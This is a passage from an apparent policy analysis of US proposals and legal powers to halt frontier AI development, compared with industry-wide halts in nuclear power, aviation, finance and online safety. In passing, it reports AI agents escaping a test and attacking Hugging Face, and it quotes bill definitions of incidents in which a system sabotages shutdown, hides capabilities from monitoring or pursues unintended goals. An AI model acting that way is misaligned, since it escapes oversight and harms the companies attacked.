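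A better answer is that AI is a matter of national security, where courts usually give presidents more freedom. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in 2025 that the major questions doctrine shouldn't apply to national security or foreign policy. The Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), weakened that argument. The Court held six to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough, so the Court did not settle whether such an exception exists.

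The tariff ruling is less of an obstacle to a ban than to tariffs. Tariffs raise revenue, a power the Constitution assigns to Congress, and IEEPA doesn't mention them. But IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions, so its text supports a ban on giving foreign companies access to frontier models better than it supported the tariffs, subject to the Berman Amendment. A ban on domestic training would still need a foreign threat and some foreign interest in the property.

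Companies might also argue that Congress cannot delegate so much power to the executive. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a system of charges that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress may delegate power if it sets a general policy and limits on how the agency pursues it. A halt is therefore more likely to fail in court because Congress hasn't clearly authorised it than because Congress lacks the power to do so, and a new statute could supply the missing authority.

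Even an unlawful order might stay in force long enough to matter. The Court decided the steel case within two months of the seizure, but the health authorities' eviction moratorium, which Congress extended for a month, lasted almost a year with only a brief gap. A president who wanted a short pause could get one before losing in court, especially if developers preferred negotiating to suing, as Anthropic did.

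### A voluntary policy with compulsory powers behind it

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency would identify by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

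Section 3 of the order, which contains the framework, does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports, so making Anthropic apply for a licence ten days later need not conflict with the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

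The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. Each company committed to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The things the controls are supposed to prevent include models hacking into other systems. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

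Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord gives the government no way to bind a company that stays out, or to penalise one that signs and then does nothing.

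## What would the bills proposed in 2026 add?

Two of the three main bills before Congress would authorize emergency orders against individual developers, and the third would impose a moratorium directly. None would let a regulator decide to halt the whole sector, and the FRONTIER Act might remove some of the executive's existing options for doing so. As of late November 2026, no federal proposal of this kind had become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

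| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | One developer and its named model or models | The company whose system the incident concerns | Everyone developing AI above a threshold, reportedly 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Enactment |
| Measures | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | Proportionate action, up to shutting a system down | A pause on advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
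| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit stated | The pause lasts until a new agency has rules and model reviews in place |
| Hearing and review | Expedited hearing; court review of final orders | Reconsideration by the department; appeals court | No hearing before a statute takes effect; constitutional challenge |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million for other breaches | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison |
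| Status | H.R. 9925, in committee | In committee | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, in committee |

### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would work

Every emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would start as a provisional order, issued by the Secretary of Commerce on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order without limit, but each renewal would require a new finding.

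A developer that applied for a hearing on the tenth day, the deadline, would get a decision by about the fortieth. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. But until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore wait 45 days before a judge considered whether the Secretary had followed the Act, longer than the 18 days that Commerce's controls on Anthropic lasted in June.

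The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for ordinary breaches such as failing to publish a safety framework, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford even the higher fine for a while, and the threat of prison would probably matter more to its executives.

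The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is less strict than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to be present, but the catastrophe can be some way off, so a model with a serious chance of causing a disaster next year might qualify today.

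A court could well reject that reading, because it gives the word "imminent" almost no effect. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI and supports the bill, evidently reads the power more narrowly. It wants the government to have tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Could one order bind several developers?

A single order probably could not cover several developers, because it must identify "the frontier developer" and "the frontier model or models". The drafters wrote "model or models" a few words after "developer", which suggests they chose the singular "developer" deliberately. Government lawyers could still cite the general rule in federal law that singular words include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. But even if a court let the Secretary list seven companies in one order, little would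 change, since the Secretary would still need evidence about each company's own model.

The clause on derived models comes closest to reaching a competitor, because it covers any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs and doesn't specify who trains it. But the order would not bind a rival that had copied the model's abilities on its own initiative, so the Secretary would be wise to issue a second order.

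Identical orders could still work quite well for a shared fault, because the Secretary may make a restriction depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. If several developers were running dangerous hacking tests without proper isolation, each could receive an order forbidding the tests until they were properly isolated. Such an order would barely affect a developer that already isolated its tests.

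The bill's real sector-wide power is rulemaking. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and every large developer would have to write and follow a framework that met them. Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow", and the first rules would be due 180 days after enactment, so it would be no use in an emergency. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding language on containment to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment duty for every developer would address the most likely common fault in that summer's incidents without waiting for an emergency.

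### What the exclusive route would close off

Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8, and a developer could sue to stop any action that bypassed the section.

This would give developers some protection against a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic, but that protection would depend on the government's stated reason. If officials restricted a model because foreign spies might use it, or because it might do less than $1 billion of damage, they could argue that the clause did not apply. The developer could reply that fear of catastrophe was a substantial part of the officials' reasoning, which would be enough to make section 8 the only lawful route. Officials who wanted to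 use another law would then have an incentive to play down the danger in their paperwork.

Oddly, the government would keep its broader powers for moderate dangers but lose them for the worst. If it found that every leading model had the same flaw and that a disaster was days away, the President could not use emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act against all the developers at once, and would have to rely on separate orders from Commerce. This would matter little for a halt to training, since courts would probably have struck down such a use of those laws anyway. It would matter more for controls on foreign access, which have a firmer legal basis.

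The clause would also cause trouble for the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that the Department of Homeland Security had no authority to shut its model down. The department could answer that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, not to an imminent risk, though officials usually shut something down after an accident because they fear another one.

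Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not mention shutdown orders, and section 8 is exclusive only among federal officials. A state could therefore argue that it could adopt its own halt, even one covering every developer operating there, though developers would argue that the federal scheme implicitly ruled this out.

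Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it in November. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would also have broader duties to report incidents, and new duties of disclosure and auditing that concern recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI with little human involvement. These standing duties would give the government more information about the pace of development but no power to slow any developer down.

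### The Kill Switch Act and its exception for tests

Homeland Security could act under the AI Kill Switch Act only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". Besides deaths and economic damage, the bill lists three kinds of incident that need not hurt anybody: a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, concealing a capability or action from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Homeland Security, unlike Commerce, could not act on a risk alone, but it could act on incidents far less serious than the catastrophes in the FRONTIER Act.

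These incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exception is sensible, since a developer shouldn't risk a shutdown for provoking bad behaviour in a laboratory. But Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), and that attack began in a test. Homeland Security would argue that the agents left the test when they escaped, and could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and it isn't obvious who would win.

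The Secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated set of controls, not just the single off switch the bill's title suggests. A company might have to be able to slow its system down, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it off, depending on how severe and immediate the risk was. These steps resemble the middle of an enforcement pyramid, except that they escalate with the danger rather than with the company's resistance.

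A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The developer could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date and no stated condition for lifting the restrictions, so it could easily outlast the danger. The FRONTIER Act is much more careful about this.

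Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu's argument that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The dispute over the June export controls supports him, because officials had to argue that letting someone use a chatbot was an export. Even a flawed power designed for the purpose would remove the need for that argument.

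### A pause that Congress starts and an agency ends

Unlike the other two bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would itself halt development above the 10²⁵ threshold that Landes reports. No official would have to find that a particular model was dangerous. The statute would impose the halt across the sector, and the regulator would have no choice about whether to begin it.

The regulator, a new cabinet-level agency, would have a good deal of influence over when the pause ended, because the end depends on its progress. A president could prolong the pause by staffing the agency slowly, or shorten it by rushing through a thin set of rules. Congress would give the executive no power to start a moratorium but considerable power to extend one, perhaps without ever having to justify the delay.

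After the pause, the agency would supervise individual systems, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. It would monitor frontier models throughout their life, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

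The bill's definition of superintelligence is very broad, which matters because the penalties are so severe. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Many researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), a step below superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban might cover a product that was already on sale. The sponsors may want that result, but the public would not expect it from the phrase "ban on superintelligence".

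### Other drafts, and an older model bill

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft uses much the same catastrophic thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but would require Commerce to go to a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Other federal agencies could not suspend the model. A judge would consider the evidence before the developer lost anything, whereas the FRONTIER Act keeps most disputes out of court until there is a final order. This would help a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly, as Anthropic does. Going to court would be slower, though judges can act within hours when they have to.

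The draft went to Congress before Amodei published his second essay on pacing, and it is noticeably milder than the essay. The essay proposes a wait before new models help build their successors. This would restrain every frontier developer at once, while the draft's halt would apply to one model at a time.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which Jacobs's office describes as bipartisan (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no operative text, so it is not yet clear whom its orders would bind. In the Senate, Thune and Klobuchar's draft relies on legal liability for harm, which would leave developers to decide when to stop.

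Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a licensing framework but has not introduced it as a bill. Only Congress could charter AI companies valued at $1 billion or more, and charters would come up for renewal after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework would bind the whole sector from the start and give officials much the same power to delay as China's filing system, but it does not define "AI company".

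A British amendment takes a different approach, with a power to shut down the data centres that house the chips. This could stop several developers without naming any of them, but it could also shut down computers used by hospitals, banks and anyone else in the same building.

The closest thing to a discretionary sector-wide power is in a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024. The bill would have created a permit system for advanced AI. Its emergency powers included a general moratorium on frontier AI, which officials could have declared without going back to Congress. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills of 2026 give officials discretion, but only over individual developers. The Sanders-Casar bill, also proposed in 2026, covers all developers but gives officials no discretion over when to begin.

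### Objections from both directions

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that government should generally deal with harms as they appear. By that standard, the Sanders-Casar pause is the worst of these measures because it would stop work that nobody has shown to be harmful. The Kill Switch Act is better because it would apply only after an incident.

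The sponsors of the milder bills reply that they are not trying to hold AI back. Moran says AI will keep advancing "and it should". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calling the bill a targeted approach aimed at a handful of companies. That narrow scope is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork for small firms. It does less to address the worry that an official will stop the wrong model, since wrongly stopping a model from one of these companies could affect millions of users.

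The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against mistakes and favouritism. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order within three days, and must rule on a developer's request to lift one within 14 days. But the duty to publish covers only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A Secretary could threaten a developer with a provisional order, extract concessions and never have to explain it publicly.

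Casar objects that slowing AI down is not enough. He wrote after Amodei's second essay that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and repeated his call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei responds that a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. No other country has joined yet, and the domestic pause would begin whether or not any did.

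Preemption, the overriding of state law, may be the biggest obstacle to the FRONTIER Act, even though it has little to do with emergencies. The bill began as part of a 269-page discussion draft whose three-year limit on state laws about how developers build models drew the most opposition, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's rewrite would address some of that criticism by letting states exceed the national standard, but that would make the standard much less useful to companies that want one set of rules.

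### Prospects after the November elections

In August Lieu said his bill had to pass "this year" because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, told a broadband industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena. He added that Congress could combine the wider AI package into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. Neither timetable now looks likely. Bills that have not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

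The next Congress should be more receptive. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Yassamin Ansari has already called for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. The president has promised never to "stifle" AI and seems unlikely to sign a moratorium. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

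Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. That would probably help the bill in the House and hurt it in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

The Kill Switch Act may have the easier path because it is short and its Republican co-author, Moran, is one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members. But Saxena reports Representative Sam Liccardo's view that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. Congress is therefore more likely to begin with reporting duties for all large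 developers than with a power to stop any of them.

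## How have other industries been halted or bound as a whole?

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and finance have a kind of power over their industries that Congress has not given anyone over AI, and they have used it on firms that had broken no rule. Some of their measures stopped an activity immediately, while others let firms continue and gave them years to make a change. The table compares six measures, including two from online safety and competition law.

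| Measure | Legal basis | Trigger | Who had to comply | Speed | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear orders, 2012 | Atomic Energy Act, section 161 | New information from Fukushima | Every holder of a reactor licence or construction permit | A year after the accident | No end date; a general rule followed in 2019 | Hearing on request within 20 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Emergency power in federal aviation law | Two crashes with a possible shared cause | US airlines, and anyone flying the plane in the US | Three days after the second crash | 20 months | Appeals court, within 60 days |
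| US short-selling ban, 2008 | Securities Exchange Act, section 12(k)(2) | Market emergency | Anyone selling short the shares of 799 financial companies | Overnight | 20 days | Appeals court, within 60 days |
| EU limits on binary options and contracts for difference, 2018 | EU financial markets regulation, article 40 | Serious concern about harm to investors | Every firm selling them to the public | Three to four months after the announcement | A year, in four terms | The regulator at each renewal; EU courts |
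| Australian online safety standards, 2024 | Online Safety Act, section 145 | Inadequate industry codes | Every service of the types covered | About three and a half years after drafting of the codes began | No end date | Parliament could disallow them; courts |
| UK open banking order, 2017 | Enterprise Act 2002 | Weak competition | Nine named banks | 27 months after the inquiry opened | Until the regulator changes it | Competition Appeal Tribunal |

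### New equipment at every nuclear plant

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors overheated. A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent orders to every company with a licence to run a power reactor or a permit to build one. The main one, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), required companies to prepare each plant for a disaster that disabled every reactor on the site at once. Operators would keep the fuel cool first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment stored on site, then with supplies from elsewhere.

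No US operator had done anything wrong. The NRC accepted that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants posed no imminent threat. It presumes that a plant following its rules is safe enough, but it can demand more when it learns something new. Fukushima had shown that one event could disable several reactors at once. The existing US requirements, introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were based on damage to part of a single reactor unit.

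Under the backfit rule, the NRC can normally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the requirement would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The rule has an exception for measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC relied on the adequate protection exception for its main order, and exempted itself from the backfit rule for a companion order on instruments in spent fuel pools.

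The exception gives the NRC a lot of freedom, because the statute doesn't define adequate protection. It is also somewhat inconsistent to say that plants need a measure for adequate protection and then let them run for nearly five years without it. The best defence is probably that a remote danger can justify a deadline for adding the measure without justifying a shutdown.

The order took effect at once, and each company had 20 days to request a hearing. It could also ask the presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect if the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Within the same 20 days, a company could tell the NRC that a requirement was unnecessary at its plant or would make the plant less safe, and the NRC could relax the requirement for that plant alone. Companies had to submit plans by February 2013 and finish the work by the end of 2016 at the latest.

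The industry helped shape the measure. In December 2011, its trade association had proposed a strategy based on flexible backup equipment. After public meetings, the NRC's staff set safety goals and left plants more choice over how to meet them. Operators already inspected one another through INPO, but the NRC still thought orders were necessary.

In 2019 the NRC replaced the orders with a general rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*. According to the NRC, the plants had implemented most of the requirements by then, so the orders had brought the improvement forward by several years. No US plant has faced a disaster on the scale of Fukushima since, and nobody knows how well the new equipment would work in one.

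The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of these orders. Its emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and its other way to bind every developer is ordinary rulemaking. A regulator that discovered a serious fault common to several developers, but no imminent catastrophic risk, would have to wait for a rule.

### Grounding an aircraft type

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the 737 MAX from US airspace and forbade US airlines to fly it anywhere. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again.

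The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data that indicated "some similarities" between the crashes. The FAA didn't claim to know the cause, but the similarities suggested a possible shared one, and because the planes were nearly identical, the agency treated that possibility as an emergency. Investigators later confirmed that the crashes shared a cause. In both, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

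Dozens of countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, while the agency was still vouching for the plane's safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA had certified the design, so grounding the plane would also reflect badly on the agency. An AI regulator that approved models before release could face the same conflict.

The airlines had to ground the plane even though they hadn't designed it and no US airline had crashed one. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. The order did allow flights without passengers for storage, testing and repairs, which Boeing and the airlines needed to fix the fault.

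The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX had no expiry date and lasted 20 months. When the agency lifted it in November 2020, a separate directive required airlines to correct each plane before it flew again. Airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). The agency could end the ban this way because it knew what was wrong with the planes and could list the repairs.

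This grounding bound every operator of one manufacturer's product, while airlines went on flying Airbus planes and older Boeings. Supporters of an AI moratorium sometimes cite groundings as a precedent, but the nearest AI equivalent would be an order to every company that runs a particular model, including cloud providers and anyone who had downloaded its weights. The AI Kill Switch Act's emergency order, which goes to a single company, would be narrower.

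### Banning short sales in a crisis

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) blamed short sellers for sudden falls in the share prices of other financial companies and banned short selling of 799 financial companies' shares. The British regulator had taken similar action a day earlier.

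The SEC can act summarily in an emergency to keep markets orderly, as Mondaq's *SEC Issues Emergency Orders Banning Certain Short Selling Practices* (2008) explains. When it banned those practices, it didn't have to show that any particular trader had manipulated prices. The SEC's announcement (2008) acknowledged that short selling normally makes prices more accurate and shares easier to trade.

The law limited the ban to 30 calendar days, including any extension. On 2 October the SEC extended it until three business days after the president signed the bank rescue bill, or until 17 October if that came first. He signed the bill the next day, and the ban ended on 8 October. Traders had 60 days to challenge the ban in court, so it ended long before that deadline.

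Unlike most emergency measures, the short-selling bans could be tested, because researchers had something to compare them with. Countries imposed and lifted the bans on different dates, some protected all shares and others only financial ones, and a few had no ban. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, used these differences to study 16,491 stocks in 30 countries between January 2008 and June 2009. They separated bans on "naked" short sales, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares, from stricter bans that also covered borrowed shares.

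The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which traders can buy and sell a share, and a wide gap makes trading expensive. Across the whole sample, bans on naked short-selling were associated with spreads 1.28 percentage points wider, and the stricter bans with spreads 1.98 points wider. The average spread was 4.05 percent.

But regulators imposed the bans when markets were in turmoil, which widens spreads anyway. Beber and Pagano therefore examined 12 countries that had banned short selling only of financial shares, using other shares in the same country as a comparison. There, spreads rose by an estimated 2.43 points under naked bans and 2.75 under stricter ones. Once the study removed changes that affected all shares on the same day, the estimates fell to 0.23 and 0.46. A further test compared each banned share with a similar exempt one in the 50 days before and after a ban began,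 and found effects about twice as large as these. The bans therefore seem to have made trading harder, and even half a point matters when the median spread is 1.24 percent, but the crisis explains most of the raw difference.

The bans also made prices absorb new information more slowly, especially in falling markets. Regulators may have wanted this, since they thought the bad news was exaggerated. But the bans mostly failed in their main aim of supporting prices. Outside the United States, financial shares under a ban did no better than exempt shares. In the United States they did better, but the government announced its bank rescue at the same time. The rescue is the more likely explanation, because another study cited by Beber and Pagano found that shares added later to the US ban list did not rise.

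Regulators also feared that a falling share price would scare off a bank's lenders and bring it down. *Short Selling Bans and Bank Stability*, a later study that Pagano co-wrote, tested this and found that the risk of default rose more at banks under a ban than at comparable banks without one. The study tried to allow for the possibility that regulators had picked the banks already in most danger, but this is difficult to rule out.

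Rules requiring short sellers to disclose their positions had a better record than the ban. Beber and Pagano found that they were associated with narrower spreads. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, had promised that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets", but by the end of the year he told Reuters that its costs seemed to outweigh its benefits. But regulators are under pressure to act in a crisis, and a ban is the most visible step they can take. European regulators banned short selling again in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

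### Bans that last three months

A binary option is a bet that pays a fixed sum if, say, a share is above a certain price at a certain time, and otherwise pays nothing. A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in an asset's price between the opening and closing of the contract. Customers usually put down only a fraction of the asset's value, which multiplies their gains and losses. The ESMA (2018) notice required sellers to display a warning that between 74 and 89 percent of retail accounts, those of ordinary customers, lost money on CFDs.

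The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) banned the sale of binary options to retail customers from 2 July 2018 and restricted contracts for difference (CFDs) from 1 August, mainly by limiting borrowing. A customer with €1,000 could take a position of no more than €30,000 in major currencies or €2,000 in cryptocurrencies. Customers could no longer lose more than the money in their accounts. Both decisions also prohibited anyone from knowingly helping to get around them.

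Each decision lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it. ESMA could act only where national regulators had not dealt with the problem adequately. It renewed the ban on binary options in October 2018 partly because national regulators had done too little, according to Mondaq's *EU Ban Relating to Binary Options Extended* (2018). After three renewals, ESMA let both measures lapse because most countries had by then adopted permanent rules that were at least as strict, as ESMA (2019) explained for CFDs. National regulators had to decide for themselves to make the temporary ban permanent.

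The renewals also let ESMA correct mistakes. At the first renewal, it exempted some binary options that were less risky for customers, such as those that could never pay back less than the original investment. It also allowed a shorter risk warning, because the original didn't fit the character limits in some online advertising.

ESMA reviewed the results in its *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020) and found that the authorised retail market in binary options had essentially disappeared. CFD trading fell, and customers paid lower costs and ran up fewer debts to their brokers. The proportion of profitable accounts hardly changed, so the restrictions seem to have limited customers' losses without making them more likely to profit.

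Some of the activity moved elsewhere. More customers asked to be classed as professionals, whom the restrictions didn't protect, and firms reported that other customers had gone to unregulated or foreign sellers. Some sellers put similar products into a different legal form. ESMA was assessing its own work, and only ten parties answered its call for evidence, eight of them from the industry. But a regulator has little reason to exaggerate evasion of its own rules, so its findings on evasion are fairly credible.

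Two firms objected that particular sellers had caused the problem, and that targeting them would have been more proportionate than restricting the product. ESMA replied that high borrowing and unlimited losses were common across the CFD market. This is the shared-fault argument for acting against a whole sector. ESMA had unusually good evidence for it because it could examine contract terms and the losses in customers' accounts.

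Firms also complained that they couldn't plan around three-month terms. EU legislators later let ESMA wait up to six months between reviews and, after two renewals, extend a measure for a year at a time. ESMA may also restrict a product before anyone has sold it. The EU therefore has the kind of sector-wide reserve power in finance that the AI Act does not give the Commission over AI models, although the finance power covers selling and not research.

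### When an industry writes an inadequate code

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets industry groups draft their own codes on harmful material. If the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, requests a code and finds the draft inadequate, she can write a binding standard for that part of the industry (eSafety Commissioner, *Explanatory Statement*, 2024). Companies in that part must then follow the standard, whether or not they had a role in the draft.

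Talks on the codes began in mid-2021. In 2023 the eSafety Commissioner accepted five of them, covering services such as social media and app stores, which took legal effect six months after registration. She wanted more work on the search engine code because generative AI had changed how search engines worked since the industry drafted it. She rejected the codes for messaging services and for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes websites, file storage and many AI tools. The standards that replaced the rejected codes came into force on 22 December 2024, after Parliament's deadline to overturn them had passed, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New world-first standards set new rules*.

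The fallback prevented any group from escaping binding rules by offering a weak code. But the groups with inadequate codes were bound a year later than the others. A regulator could discourage this by having a draft standard ready before codes are due.

The standard for designated internet services covers two kinds of AI business. The eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines the first, a "high impact generative AI" service, as one that lets users generate material and lacks sufficient controls against producing pornography or material that Australian law bans outright. Some "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, are in this group. The second kind, a "model distribution platform", makes AI models available and lets users upload them.

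Services in the first category can leave it by improving their safeguards. After a consultation, the eSafety Commissioner clarified that a service is outside the category if its controls make it unlikely that anyone could use it to generate such material (*Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard*, 2024). That service has a lighter burden, but it must still meet the basic duties of all designated internet services, such as having policies against misuse. An AI moratorium could similarly exempt developers that met a defined safety condition, provided that somebody could check whether they met it.

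The second category covers businesses such as Hugging Face because they host other people's models, whether or not they also train their own. Laws that apply only to frontier developers would not cover these businesses or outside testing firms. Platforms can't control what a user does with a model after downloading it, but they can set terms of use and remove models whose uploaders break those terms.

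The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) lets the commissioner demand documents about a service's risk assessments and requires services to notify her of some changes to features that could generate high-impact material. The maximum penalty for breaking a standard is A$49.5 million. In late 2025, after a formal warning, the company behind several popular nudify sites blocked Australian users, and Hugging Face tightened its terms after the commissioner raised concerns. These are early signs that the standard has some effect, but people can often reach a blocked site through a virtual private network, and there is no good measure yet of whether less of the material exists.

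The industry has since written further codes to protect children from age-inappropriate content. These also apply to generative AI services, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety publishes guidance ahead of new codes coming into force*. All of these rules concern what a service produces or distributes and don't restrict how large a model a company may train.

### Fixing a market without finding fault

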